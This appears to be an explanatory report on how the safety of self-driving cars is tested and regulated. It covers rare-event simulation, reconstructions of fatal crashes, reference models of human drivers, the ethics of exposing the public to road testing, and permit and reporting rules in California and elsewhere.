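Ding Zhao and other researchers at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to self-driving cars and called the method *accelerated evaluation*. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated collision-avoidance system against cars cutting in. They took 403,581 real lane changes, recorded by 98 cars over more than 2 million miles, and described each by the other car's speed, its distance and the time to collision. They fitted curves to these values and searched for a more dangerous version of the traffic that would produce crashes efficiently.

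The method needed an average of 7,840 simulations to estimate the true value to within 20% with 80% confidence, compared with 55 million for ordinary sampling, which is the basis for the claim that it is 7,000 times faster. Finding the right version of the traffic took another 24,000 simulations, and counting these reduces the gain to about 1,700 times. Earlier studies by the same group reported gains of between 100 and 100,000 times, with the largest for the rarest events.

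They estimated one crash per 1.35 million lane changes, which is more than three times the number of lane changes the researchers had recorded. The data therefore probably didn't include the most dangerous cut-ins, and their frequency had to be estimated from curves fitted to milder ones. Extreme value theory extrapolates in the same way. Huang and colleagues warn that if a single curve has to fit all the data, everyday driving dominates the fit and the errors in the tail can be large, so they used separate curves for the body of the data and for the tail.

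O'Kelly and colleagues tested complete driving software, including the part that interprets camera images. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with the test car and five others, which imitated human drivers recorded on the same road. An algorithm repeatedly shifted the traffic towards conditions that had produced the shortest times to collision. In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the test car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

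"Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation" reports that, for each processor used, simulation was 10 to 300 times as fast as testing on real roads. Much of the speed-up comes from running many simulations in parallel and faster than real time. Importance sampling itself produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

Even that gain depends on whether the learning runs are counted. For a simpler driving program that relied on lidar, the researchers used 500,000 runs to learn which traffic to simulate and another 100,000 to make the estimate. For the rarest events, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a more precise answer. For the camera-based program, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the estimate from a further 50,000 had less than half the standard error of an estimate from 50,000 ordinary runs. The learning runs are also less of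 a burden if engineers can reuse the dangerous traffic to test several software versions.

The weights can become unstable in long or complicated simulations because each one is a product of ratios, one for every random choice in the run. With 1,000 choices, a ratio of 0.99 at each gives a weight of 0.00004, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far their algorithm could move from normal traffic, which kept the weights stable but probably also limited the speed-up.

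### The curse of rarity

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, changed the behaviour of surrounding vehicles only at critical moments. They trained the software that controlled these vehicles by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and gives the software no information about crashes, so they removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The software could then learn when an aggressive manoeuvre would test the car.

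They used this traffic to test a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with the surrounding vehicles simulated, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The car had real brakes and tyres, but its sensors couldn't detect the simulated vehicles, so the test reveals little about how often the car would fail to detect real ones.

Liu and Feng (2024) call the underlying problem the *curse of rarity*. Suppose one second of driving in a million is critical. A recording of 100 million seconds, or about 28,000 hours, contains only 100 critical seconds, spread over many kinds of situation. A learning system learns almost nothing about crashes from the rest, which still adds noise to its training. If the cars become ten times safer, a recording of the same length contains only ten critical seconds, so further improvements in safety become harder to learn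 and to measure.

The problem also affects simulators, because simulated people have to behave realistically in an emergency. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) point out that collision avoidance is often underrepresented in the data used to train models of human driving. A model can therefore imitate everyday traffic well but still brake or swerve unrealistically just before a crash. They build their model from what psychologists know about perception and decisions instead of relying on driving records alone.

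Another approach starts from crashes that have already happened. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) searches variations of such crashes for ones the automation handles badly. Engineers don't have to wait for rare events, and each failure found gives them something to fix. But the failures alone don't give a crash rate, because they don't show how often each situation occurs on the road. O'Kelly and colleagues make the same criticism of simulations that look for any crash at all.

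### Simulated versions of real fatal crashes

Waymo has tested its software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues first put the software in the place of the road user who started each crash. It started none of them and never needed an urgent manoeuvre. This isn't very surprising, because a car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will not start a crash by speeding or running a red light. When the software replaced the road user who had to respond, it prevented an estimated 82% of the crashes.

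The people in the original crashes avoided none of them, so any system that avoids a few will look better. Waymo therefore compares these results with a model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning someone who is sober and already looking at the danger.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk (7% compared with 16%). NIEON is a demanding standard because many real drivers are distracted, tired or drunk. But with only 16 cases, a mistake in reconstructing one or two could change the result noticeably, and all the authors worked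 for Waymo.

Reconstructing human crashes also leaves out situations that people handle easily and software doesn't. A human driver would rarely drag a pedestrian while trying to pull over, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco, so old crash records are unlikely to include a case like it. Reconstructions measure how well the software handles known human failures, but estimating how often it fails in new ways requires other evidence.

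### A more detailed model of a human driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person will react, while ReD also predicts what the person will do and can change its plan as the situation develops. Waymo says it uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and has released the research code for non-commercial use.

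The model, which Schumann and colleagues describe in detail, is based on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid unpleasant surprises. The simulated driver expects to stay in lane, keep a steady speed and not hit anything. It also expects other drivers to follow the rules until they visibly break them. Surprise builds up as the situation departs from these expectations, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

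In one example, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The driver behind needs 0.6 seconds to perceive this from the growing image of the car ahead. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2. The total response time is 1.4 seconds.

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two scenarios, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested the same settings in a third, where a car turned right into the driver's path at an intersection. They compared the model with the first responses of 26 people in each of two versions of this scenario, recorded in a driving simulator. The median reaction times of the model and the people generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. This is good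 evidence that the model works in a situation it was not fitted to, although the situation involved only one other vehicle.

The model matched human drivers less well in other respects. When the oncoming car drifted only partly into the lane, the model typically started steering at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs. At the intersection, when the other car didn't stop before turning, about one person in ten crashed without noticeably reacting. The researchers suspect these people were distracted, and the model leaves out distraction.

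A model that behaves like typical people may not be the right standard for a careful and competent driver. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, that fell to 52%. A self-driving car that crashed in 65% of these runs would do better than the first version of the model but worse than the second. The published results compare the model only with people, so they don't show how Waymo's software performs against ReD.

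United Nations rules require an automated system to reduce risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and include two models of such a driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful these models are. The choice of model can make a large difference. In simulations of frontal crashes caused by cars cutting in, one reference model avoided 38.5% of the crashes and another avoided 81.8% of the same crashes.

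### Deciding where and when to test next

Most companies will still need road tests, but they can use the results so far to decide how much more to drive and where. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) calculate how much testing a manufacturer should do each quarter. Their method rewards the manufacturer for showing that the system is safe and penalizes it for every harmful event during testing. It then works backwards from the last quarter to find the best plan for every possible test record.

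The manufacturer's belief about the failure rate is a Gamma distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. After *k* events in *n* units of distance, *α* becomes *α* + *k* and *β* becomes *β* + *n*. In effect, *α* is the number of events and *β* is the distance driven. Evidence from simulation sets the starting values of both, as if the cars had already driven some distance on the road.

In one example, Morton and colleagues start with a failure rate of half the permitted limit and a variance of 0.1, which gives *α* = 2.5 and *β* = 5. If the limit is the human death rate, one unit of distance is 92 million miles, so the simulation results count as much as about 460 million miles of driving with 2.5 deaths. Then 49 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence, compared with RAND's 275 million. If one death occurs, about 187 million miles are needed.

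The saving depends entirely on trusting the simulator. If it is wrong and the cars are as deadly as human drivers, they still have a 59% chance of completing the 49 million miles without a death. The method can also make testing longer. If the simulated failure rate is at or above the limit, the company has to drive more miles than it would without simulation. This can also happen if the simulated rate is slightly below the limit and the simulator is only moderately reliable.

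The calculation also shows when a company should stop. If a system has already failed more often than the limit allows, an immediate large test at 95% confidence makes sense only if the company values success at least 1,800 times as much as preventing a harmful event. Morton and colleagues consider it unrealistic that a manufacturer would care so little about harm, particularly deaths. A series of smaller tests can still be worthwhile if few miles have been driven or engineers expect to improve the system.

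Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, present a method for choosing where and when to drive. They divided a road network into 16 groups of routes and the day into eight periods, for 128 combinations. After 25 random test drives, the method estimates the risk of each combination. It rules out those with a risk above a fixed limit and picks the one likely to provide the most information. As the estimates improve, it allows riskier combinations.

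In a numerical experiment, this method reached the required accuracy in 100 drives, the minimum the researchers had set, while random testing took 564. The average risk per drive was also lower than in random testing. However, the data came from a month of human driving, and an event counted as risky if another object was within 10 feet and getting closer. The experiment shows that the method can map everyday risk efficiently, but not that it can find the rare failures of a self-driving car. Arief and colleagues also warn of "local confidence", where results from a few chosen places seem to apply everywhere.

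Testing in stages could considerably reduce the danger to the public. A company could start on quiet streets in daylight and add school zones or night driving only once it had evidence from easier conditions. But failures on easy streets may have little to do with failures near schools, so the company eventually has to test in the harder places too.

### Checking a simulator against the road

Any error in a simulator, or in the assumed frequency of dangerous situations, carries over into the estimated crash rate. In the lane-change example, suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once in 50,000 lane changes instead of the assumed once in 100,000. The estimated crash rate is then half the true rate, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

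Human drivers can supply some of the data needed to correct this. A company can put sensors on ordinary cars and count dangerous cut-ins without exposing anyone to its automation. In the Michigan data, drivers changed lanes about once every 5 miles. At that rate, measuring the frequency of a cut-in that happens once in 100,000 lane changes to within 20% would take about 48 million miles. This method doesn't reduce the miles needed, but the driving adds no risk. However, O'Kelly and colleagues note that such data don't show how people behave around self-driving cars.

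Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car itself. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one software version. A new version might, very rarely, confuse human drivers by doing something odd and cause a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react the same way, the simulator will miss the problem. This is a sound objection to relying on simulation alone for extremely low crash rates. It doesn't show how large the errors are in practice, and a simulator with known errors can still find many faults.

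Checking a simulator against real driving takes more miles when the event is rarer. Measuring a real rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the rate Waymo predicted for minor contacts in Phoenix, one per 131,000 miles, observing that many would take about 13 million miles, which its driverless fleet now covers in roughly three weeks. Observing 96 deaths at the rate for human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, the same distance RAND calculated for measuring the death rate directly. Companies can therefore check their simulators for minor crashes, but have to assume that a simulator that predicts those accurately also does so for fatal crashes.

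Little direct evidence shows that simulated crash rates match real ones. O'Kelly and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling in the same simulator, and Huang and colleagues compared theirs with an earlier version of their method. Both comparisons test the statistical methods but not whether the simulations are realistic. O'Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simulated drivers reproduced the rates of lane changes, hard braking and collisions in recorded highway traffic. Waymo's early driverless miles in Phoenix were too few to test its prediction there.

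Waymo is in the best position to improve on this. It runs new software versions through past driving data, which it calls simulated deployments. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company estimates collision rates from these simulations and compares the rates with human benchmarks, and that neither simulation nor real driving is enough alone to decide whether a car is ready. Since then, Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes in driverless service to measure their injury crash rate quite precisely. If the company published the rates it had predicted from simulation for the same software and streets, outsiders could see how accurate those predictions were.

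## Who may expose the public to test vehicles, and on what terms

A company that tests self-driving cars on public roads puts people at risk without their consent, in the hope of preventing more deaths later. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many people the testing is likely to hurt, how much the company learns from it, and who gets to decide.

### What proof by driving would cost

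If test cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, RAND's shortest test of 275 million miles would involve about 3 deaths and 210 reported injuries. The 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20% would involve about 96 deaths and 6,800 injuries.

Whether deaths in testing add to total road deaths depends on what the test miles replace. If someone rides in a robotaxi instead of driving, a human driver would have covered that distance anyway, with the usual risk. If an employee supervises a car round a test loop, as Uber's did in Tempe, nobody would otherwise have made the trip, so any crash is an additional one.

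Suppose a fleet has a death rate 20% below the human rate and drives 275 million miles. On average, the test prevents 0.6 deaths if every mile replaces human driving and adds 2.4 if none does. It breaks even when 80% of the miles replace human driving. In general, the break-even share is the fleet's death rate divided by the human rate.

Most supervised testing replaces almost no human driving, so even a very safe test car adds some danger. Robotaxis replace more human driving. If a fleet drives 44% of its miles without passengers, as in the analysis of Waymo's trips, and every passenger would otherwise have driven, the fleet has to be at least 44% safer per mile than human drivers to avoid adding danger.

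### The case for early release

In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives would be lost while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves as an answer. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares a policy that releases self-driving cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

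RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares early release with waiting in 500 scenarios. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. Over 30 years, it saved at least about as many lives as waiting in every scenario, and in some it saved over half a million more. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report's claim that the number of lives saved can be large even in the short term.

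In this argument, releasing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers prevents some deaths as the cars replace those drivers, and wide use gives engineers more experience to learn from, so the cars improve sooner. The people whom drunk or distracted drivers kill during a delay didn't consent to that risk either.

A simplified example, with invented values and steady improvement, shows how much depends on the cars' learning. Suppose self-driving cars replace human drivers for 300 billion miles a year, a tenth of American driving, on which those drivers would cause 3,270 deaths.

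| What happens over 20 years | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Cars start 10% safer than human drivers and become 90% safer in 10 years | 46,000 |
| Cars start 20% more dangerous and become 90% safer in 10 years | 41,000 |
| Cars start 10% safer, but a severe crash takes them off the road from year 3 to year 12 | 16,000 |
| The company waits 15 years and releases cars that are 90% safer | 15,000 |
| Cars start 10% safer and never improve | 6,500 |

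If the cars learn quickly, releasing them early is much better than waiting, even if they start out driving worse than people. A ten-year halt after a severe crash removes nearly all of that advantage. If the cars don't learn at all, waiting is better, but that case is extreme because a company could presumably update released cars with what it learned in testing.

The study can't show which of these futures is likely. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, their documentation of the model, that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those values, along with others such as how much extra travel the cars cause and whether owners can upgrade them. The finding that waiting never saves more lives in the long run therefore applies only to the conditions they tried.

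Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assume the cars' safety is perfectly known at release. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes 55 billion miles by the exact test, and cars that were really 10% safer would cause about 540 deaths over that distance. No company can drive that far before release, so a regulator who adopts the 10% rule would have to apply it to an uncertain estimate, and some of the cars that passed would be more dangerous than human drivers.

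### Consent and fairness

In the example where the cars start out 20% more dangerous, they cause about 600 extra deaths in just under two years before they become safer than human drivers. Many more lives are saved in later years as a result, but the people saved are mostly not those who were put at risk early on. Adding up lives doesn't settle whether a company may put strangers at risk to save others later.

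Goedicke and colleagues apply the principles of the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics used in medicine, to road testing. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A passenger in a test car can give it, but a company can't ask every pedestrian the car might meet. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and to proceed only if the expected benefits exceed them. Justice requires a fair division of risks and benefits, but in road testing the public bears the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge.

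The Common Rule, the set of federal regulations built on these principles, doesn't directly apply because most road testing has no federal funding. It is also unclear whether a passing cyclist counts as a human subject. Goedicke and colleagues draw ethical norms from the rule and look for a substitute for individual consent.

Goedicke and colleagues compare road testing to emergency medicine, where researchers sometimes have to test a treatment on unconscious patients. A review board can approve such a study if the researchers consult representatives of the community and publish information about the results. Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by a public authority can play a similar role, if the authority knows enough about the tests to give informed consent on the community's behalf.

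The comparison with emergency research is useful, but it makes the companies' case look stronger than it is. An unconscious patient in an emergency study is already in danger and may benefit from the treatment. A pedestrian gains nothing from the particular car that passes, and can avoid it only by staying off the street. But societies already let people impose small risks on each other without asking, and requiring consent from every bystander would rule out nearly all road testing and much ordinary driving.

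A self-driving fleet can be safer overall and still be unfair, because it can put some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians, and the fleet would cause 80, 30 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Koopman and Wagner list this among the things a safety target should account for, and it is a good reason to set separate limits on the risk to people outside the car.

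### Release without proof

Koopman and Wagner accept that a company will have to release its cars before anyone can prove them safe. They ask it to meet four conditions:

- It has done as much testing, simulation and analysis as is practicable, and the results support an expectation that the cars are safe enough.
- It has followed established engineering standards, including for the conventional parts of the software.
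- It monitors the cars after release and fixes the causes of near misses without waiting for deaths.
- It has a strong and open safety culture, in which nobody excuses poor initial quality by promising to update the software later.

They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a test program of 10 million road miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings. A kind of event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road test. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be missing from the recordings, and a released fleet will encounter one of those 18 roughly every 5 million miles.

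The conditions are sensible, but outsiders would have trouble checking some of them. A regulator can check engineering standards by reading a company's documents, but safety culture is harder to inspect, and a company with a poor one may be the last to notice. Monitoring works only if the company reports honestly, which Cruise did not do after its car dragged a pedestrian.

Koopman and Wagner also consider giving self-driving cars a driving test like the one people take. The human test is short because examiners can assume that anyone old enough to take it already has many of the needed abilities, including common sense in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can yet assume that about software, so a self-driving car could pass the same test and still lack common sense.

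### California's permits

California has some of the most detailed testing rules. It revised them on 28 April 2026, and a company now needs separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and commercial deployment. For supervised testing, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety driver in the driver's seat. Tesla has used a safety monitor in the passenger seat in Austin, an arrangement that would need a driverless permit in California.

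Before testing on public roads, a company must test its cars in controlled conditions that match those on the intended roads as closely as practicable, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and describe its safety case. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case. During testing, members of the public may ride only if nobody pays for the trip.

Before driverless testing, a company must complete 50,000 supervised miles that cover its whole intended operational design domain. It must also report its crashes, system failures and hard braking, and be able to monitor the cars remotely and continuously. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 driverless miles, also covering the whole domain, before commercial deployment. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, of which 400,000 may come from other states.

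These distances expose the public to little danger. Cars as deadly as human drivers would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of killing someone in 50,000 miles, and cars ten times deadlier would have about a 1 in 180 chance. But such short distances also provide very little evidence. For cars that complete their test miles without a reported crash, the table shows the highest rate of such crashes still possible at 95% confidence, relative to the RAND rate for all human drivers.

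| Requirement | Miles | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a car permit | 25,000 | 63 times the human rate |
| One testing stage, cars | 50,000 | 32 times |
| One testing stage, heavy trucks | 500,000 | 3 times |

The decision therefore rests mainly on the safety case. For deployment, the DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this term and that the department has wide discretion to grant and revoke permits. This discretion is probably unavoidable when statistics can't decide the matter, but it makes the outcome depend on the department's expertise.

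The rules also leave gaps after a permit is issued. A company must apply again, with at least 25,000 more supervised miles, to take driverless test cars into a new area or onto a new type of road, but not to change their software. The application names the software version, but California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls this only "a marker in time" because versions change regularly. A company can also raise the top speed by up to 15 mph without approval, even though going from 25 to 40 mph makes the braking distance about 2.6 times as long.

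Once testing has begun, the DMV can shrink the fleet, limit its hours or area, or order a safety driver back into the car. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, but must act at once if severe injury is likely before it can finish investigating. Since July 2026, police have been able to report a car's traffic violations to the company, which must forward the report to the DMV within 72 hours. In an emergency, local officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

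In California, cities have much less say than the state over whether testing happens. Before driverless testing, a company must give local authorities written notice of the roads, times and number of cars, but the rules don't require their agreement. If a public authority's approval is to stand in for the consent of people on the street, that approval comes from the state. Residents could comment on the draft rules, and the DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit. The California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates robotaxi services.

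Covington expects further disputes because the California Teamsters union has vowed to sue and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Rules elsewhere

CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says California had lost considerable ground on heavy trucks to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment. A 2025 Texas law requires a company to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the automation fails, and it must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The law sets no minimum mileage, and a company that keeps a human driver in the vehicle doesn't need this authorization. The department can suspend or withdraw authorization if the vehicles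 endanger the public.

The federal government regulates vehicle design but doesn't issue testing permits. NHTSA encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments but, as Covington explains, doesn't require or approve them. Companies must report crashes under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

A car without a steering wheel or pedals might not meet the federal design standards. Established carmakers may test such cars on public roads if they agree not to sell them afterwards. Other companies can apply for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year and requires evidence that the design is about as safe as one that meets the standard. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would have raised the limit to 100,000 in stages. The Senate never passed it, and later bills have proposed similar increases.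 A higher limit would let companies gather miles much faster, but it would also expose more of the public to the cars.

In the United Kingdom, a company needs no special permit for a trial if a driver or operator, on board or remote, is ready to take over and the vehicle is roadworthy and insured. Under the government's advisory code for trials, companies should prepare a safety case, publish a shortened version and record data that investigators can use after an incident. Police can stop a dangerous trial under ordinary traffic law.

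The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard for cars that the government authorizes to drive themselves, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, before the full system starts in 2027. A pilot needs a permit, which the authorities can suspend or withdraw. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must also consent, which gives British cities a power that cities in California don't have.

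China's national trial rules of 2021 require a trained person in the vehicle, testing on a closed track first, and insurance. Before carrying passengers or goods in a trial service, a company must complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of road testing in the area. In China, too, the required distance can't show much about crash rates. The company must report serious crashes within 24 hours, and the local authorities can end the trial. Cities including Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan have since allowed cars with nobody on board.

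Goedicke and colleagues also describe the rules in Singapore and Sweden. Singapore first confined test cars to lightly used roads fitted with its own instruments. It requires a data recorder in a government-approved format. The government may therefore be able to check a company's data independently. Sweden lets applicants propose their own safety criteria and gives them up to a year to report an incident. It requires a safety driver, who may be outside the vehicle.

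### Rules for the supervisor

California requires safety drivers to have a clean recent driving record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years, and to train in defensive driving and in recovering from dangerous situations. Training must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the automation. This rule seems to assume that a rough prototype needs the most skilled driver. That is reasonable, but drivers become more complacent as the automation improves.

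The rules do little to check whether a safety driver stays alert. They require no driver-facing camera and no second person, and they limit working hours only for people who drive heavy trucks. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it will reduce their fatigue, but the rules have no similar requirement for the safety driver in a car. None of the 14 subjects that the safety case must cover is specifically the safety driver's attention. Phone use like Rafaela Vasquez's in Tempe could go unnoticed under these rules if the employer didn't check.

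This would be fairly cheap to fix. A regulator could require a camera that detects when a safety driver looks away, and ask for a monthly count of long glances away from the road. The regulator could also have the company stage harmless failures on a closed track and measure how many its safety drivers catch. The results would give a rough estimate of *m*, the chance that a safety driver misses a failure, but the estimate would probably be too low because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

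### Rules for the evidence

California now requires every testing company to report its mileage monthly, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. These reports could fill the largest gap in the record of harm from supervised testing. A year of testing in the state covers about 9 million miles. At the rates of human drivers, we would expect about 17 reported crashes, 7 injuries and 0.1 deaths over that distance. A year of reports could therefore be enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 50% and the injury rate to within about 75%, but it would provide almost no information about the death rate.

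The mileage requirement took effect 120 days after the rules did, which was in late August 2026 if the 120 days run from the rules' adoption. Only a month or so of reports can exist so far. The state also requires companies to send it the full crash reports they file with NHTSA, and will keep the same reporting rules even if the federal government drops its own.

Reports of dangerous situations are less complete. A company must report hard braking only when the automation does the braking, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. If the automation fails to detect a pedestrian and the safety driver brakes hard, that isn't a braking event under the rule and may not count as a system failure either. The count will therefore include many false alarms and may leave out the errors that matter most, particularly on city streets with lower limits.

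A better rule would cover every emergency manoeuvre at any speed, no matter who or what started it. Defining these manoeuvres by measured deceleration and distance to other road users would leave companies less room for interpretation than the old disengagement reports did.

The rule on crash recordings has a similar gap. Companies must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the impact, so this rule alone wouldn't guarantee a recording of the dragging in a similar case. But the DMV can request any other video and suspend a company that doesn't respond.

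### Sharing what the tests find

Goedicke and colleagues want companies to give the public something in return for the risk. They propose that a company share basic information about normal driving, enough detail about each disengagement for others to reconstruct it, and as much as possible about every collision. Companies would publish the disengagement and collision data within one or two weeks, in a common machine-readable format. California's older reports were hard to use partly because companies wrote them as unstructured text. Many of Waymo's entries described only an unwanted movement of the vehicle.

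Sharing reconstructions of dangerous situations could reduce the road testing needed, because a street that one company's cars handle badly may also cause problems for another's. Suppose ten companies would each have to encounter a certain situation once before they could fix their software's response to it. If the first company shared a reconstruction, the other nine could test their software on it in a simulator. Each would still have to find out whether its own software had the problem, and a fix for one system might not work for another.

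Companies have reason to object to sharing their driving data, which cost a great deal to collect and would help competitors. Some of the recordings could also identify passengers or passers-by. Goedicke and colleagues think a rule requiring companies to disclose only failures and near misses would avoid most of the privacy problem, because companies wouldn't have to report where a passenger was travelling. They also argue that American trade secret law wouldn't block mandatory disclosure to a government. A harder legal question is whether such a rule would take private property without compensation, since the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property.

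An independent organization could hold the data and decide who sees what. Aviation already works this way in the United States, where the non-profit company MITRE manages a shared database of safety problems. Regulators and researchers could get the full record of a near miss, and competitors could get a reconstruction without the company's name or the passengers' identities.

Mileage is much simpler to share. A monthly total for each company, split by road type and into supervised and driverless miles, would reveal little about how the software works. Because the Standing General Order is meant to find defects, a separate national rule might be better for collecting mileage. California's reports may also be of limited use to outsiders, because companies can ask the DMV to withhold confidential business information. If a rule made mileage and crash counts public in every case, anyone could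 calculate a crash rate.
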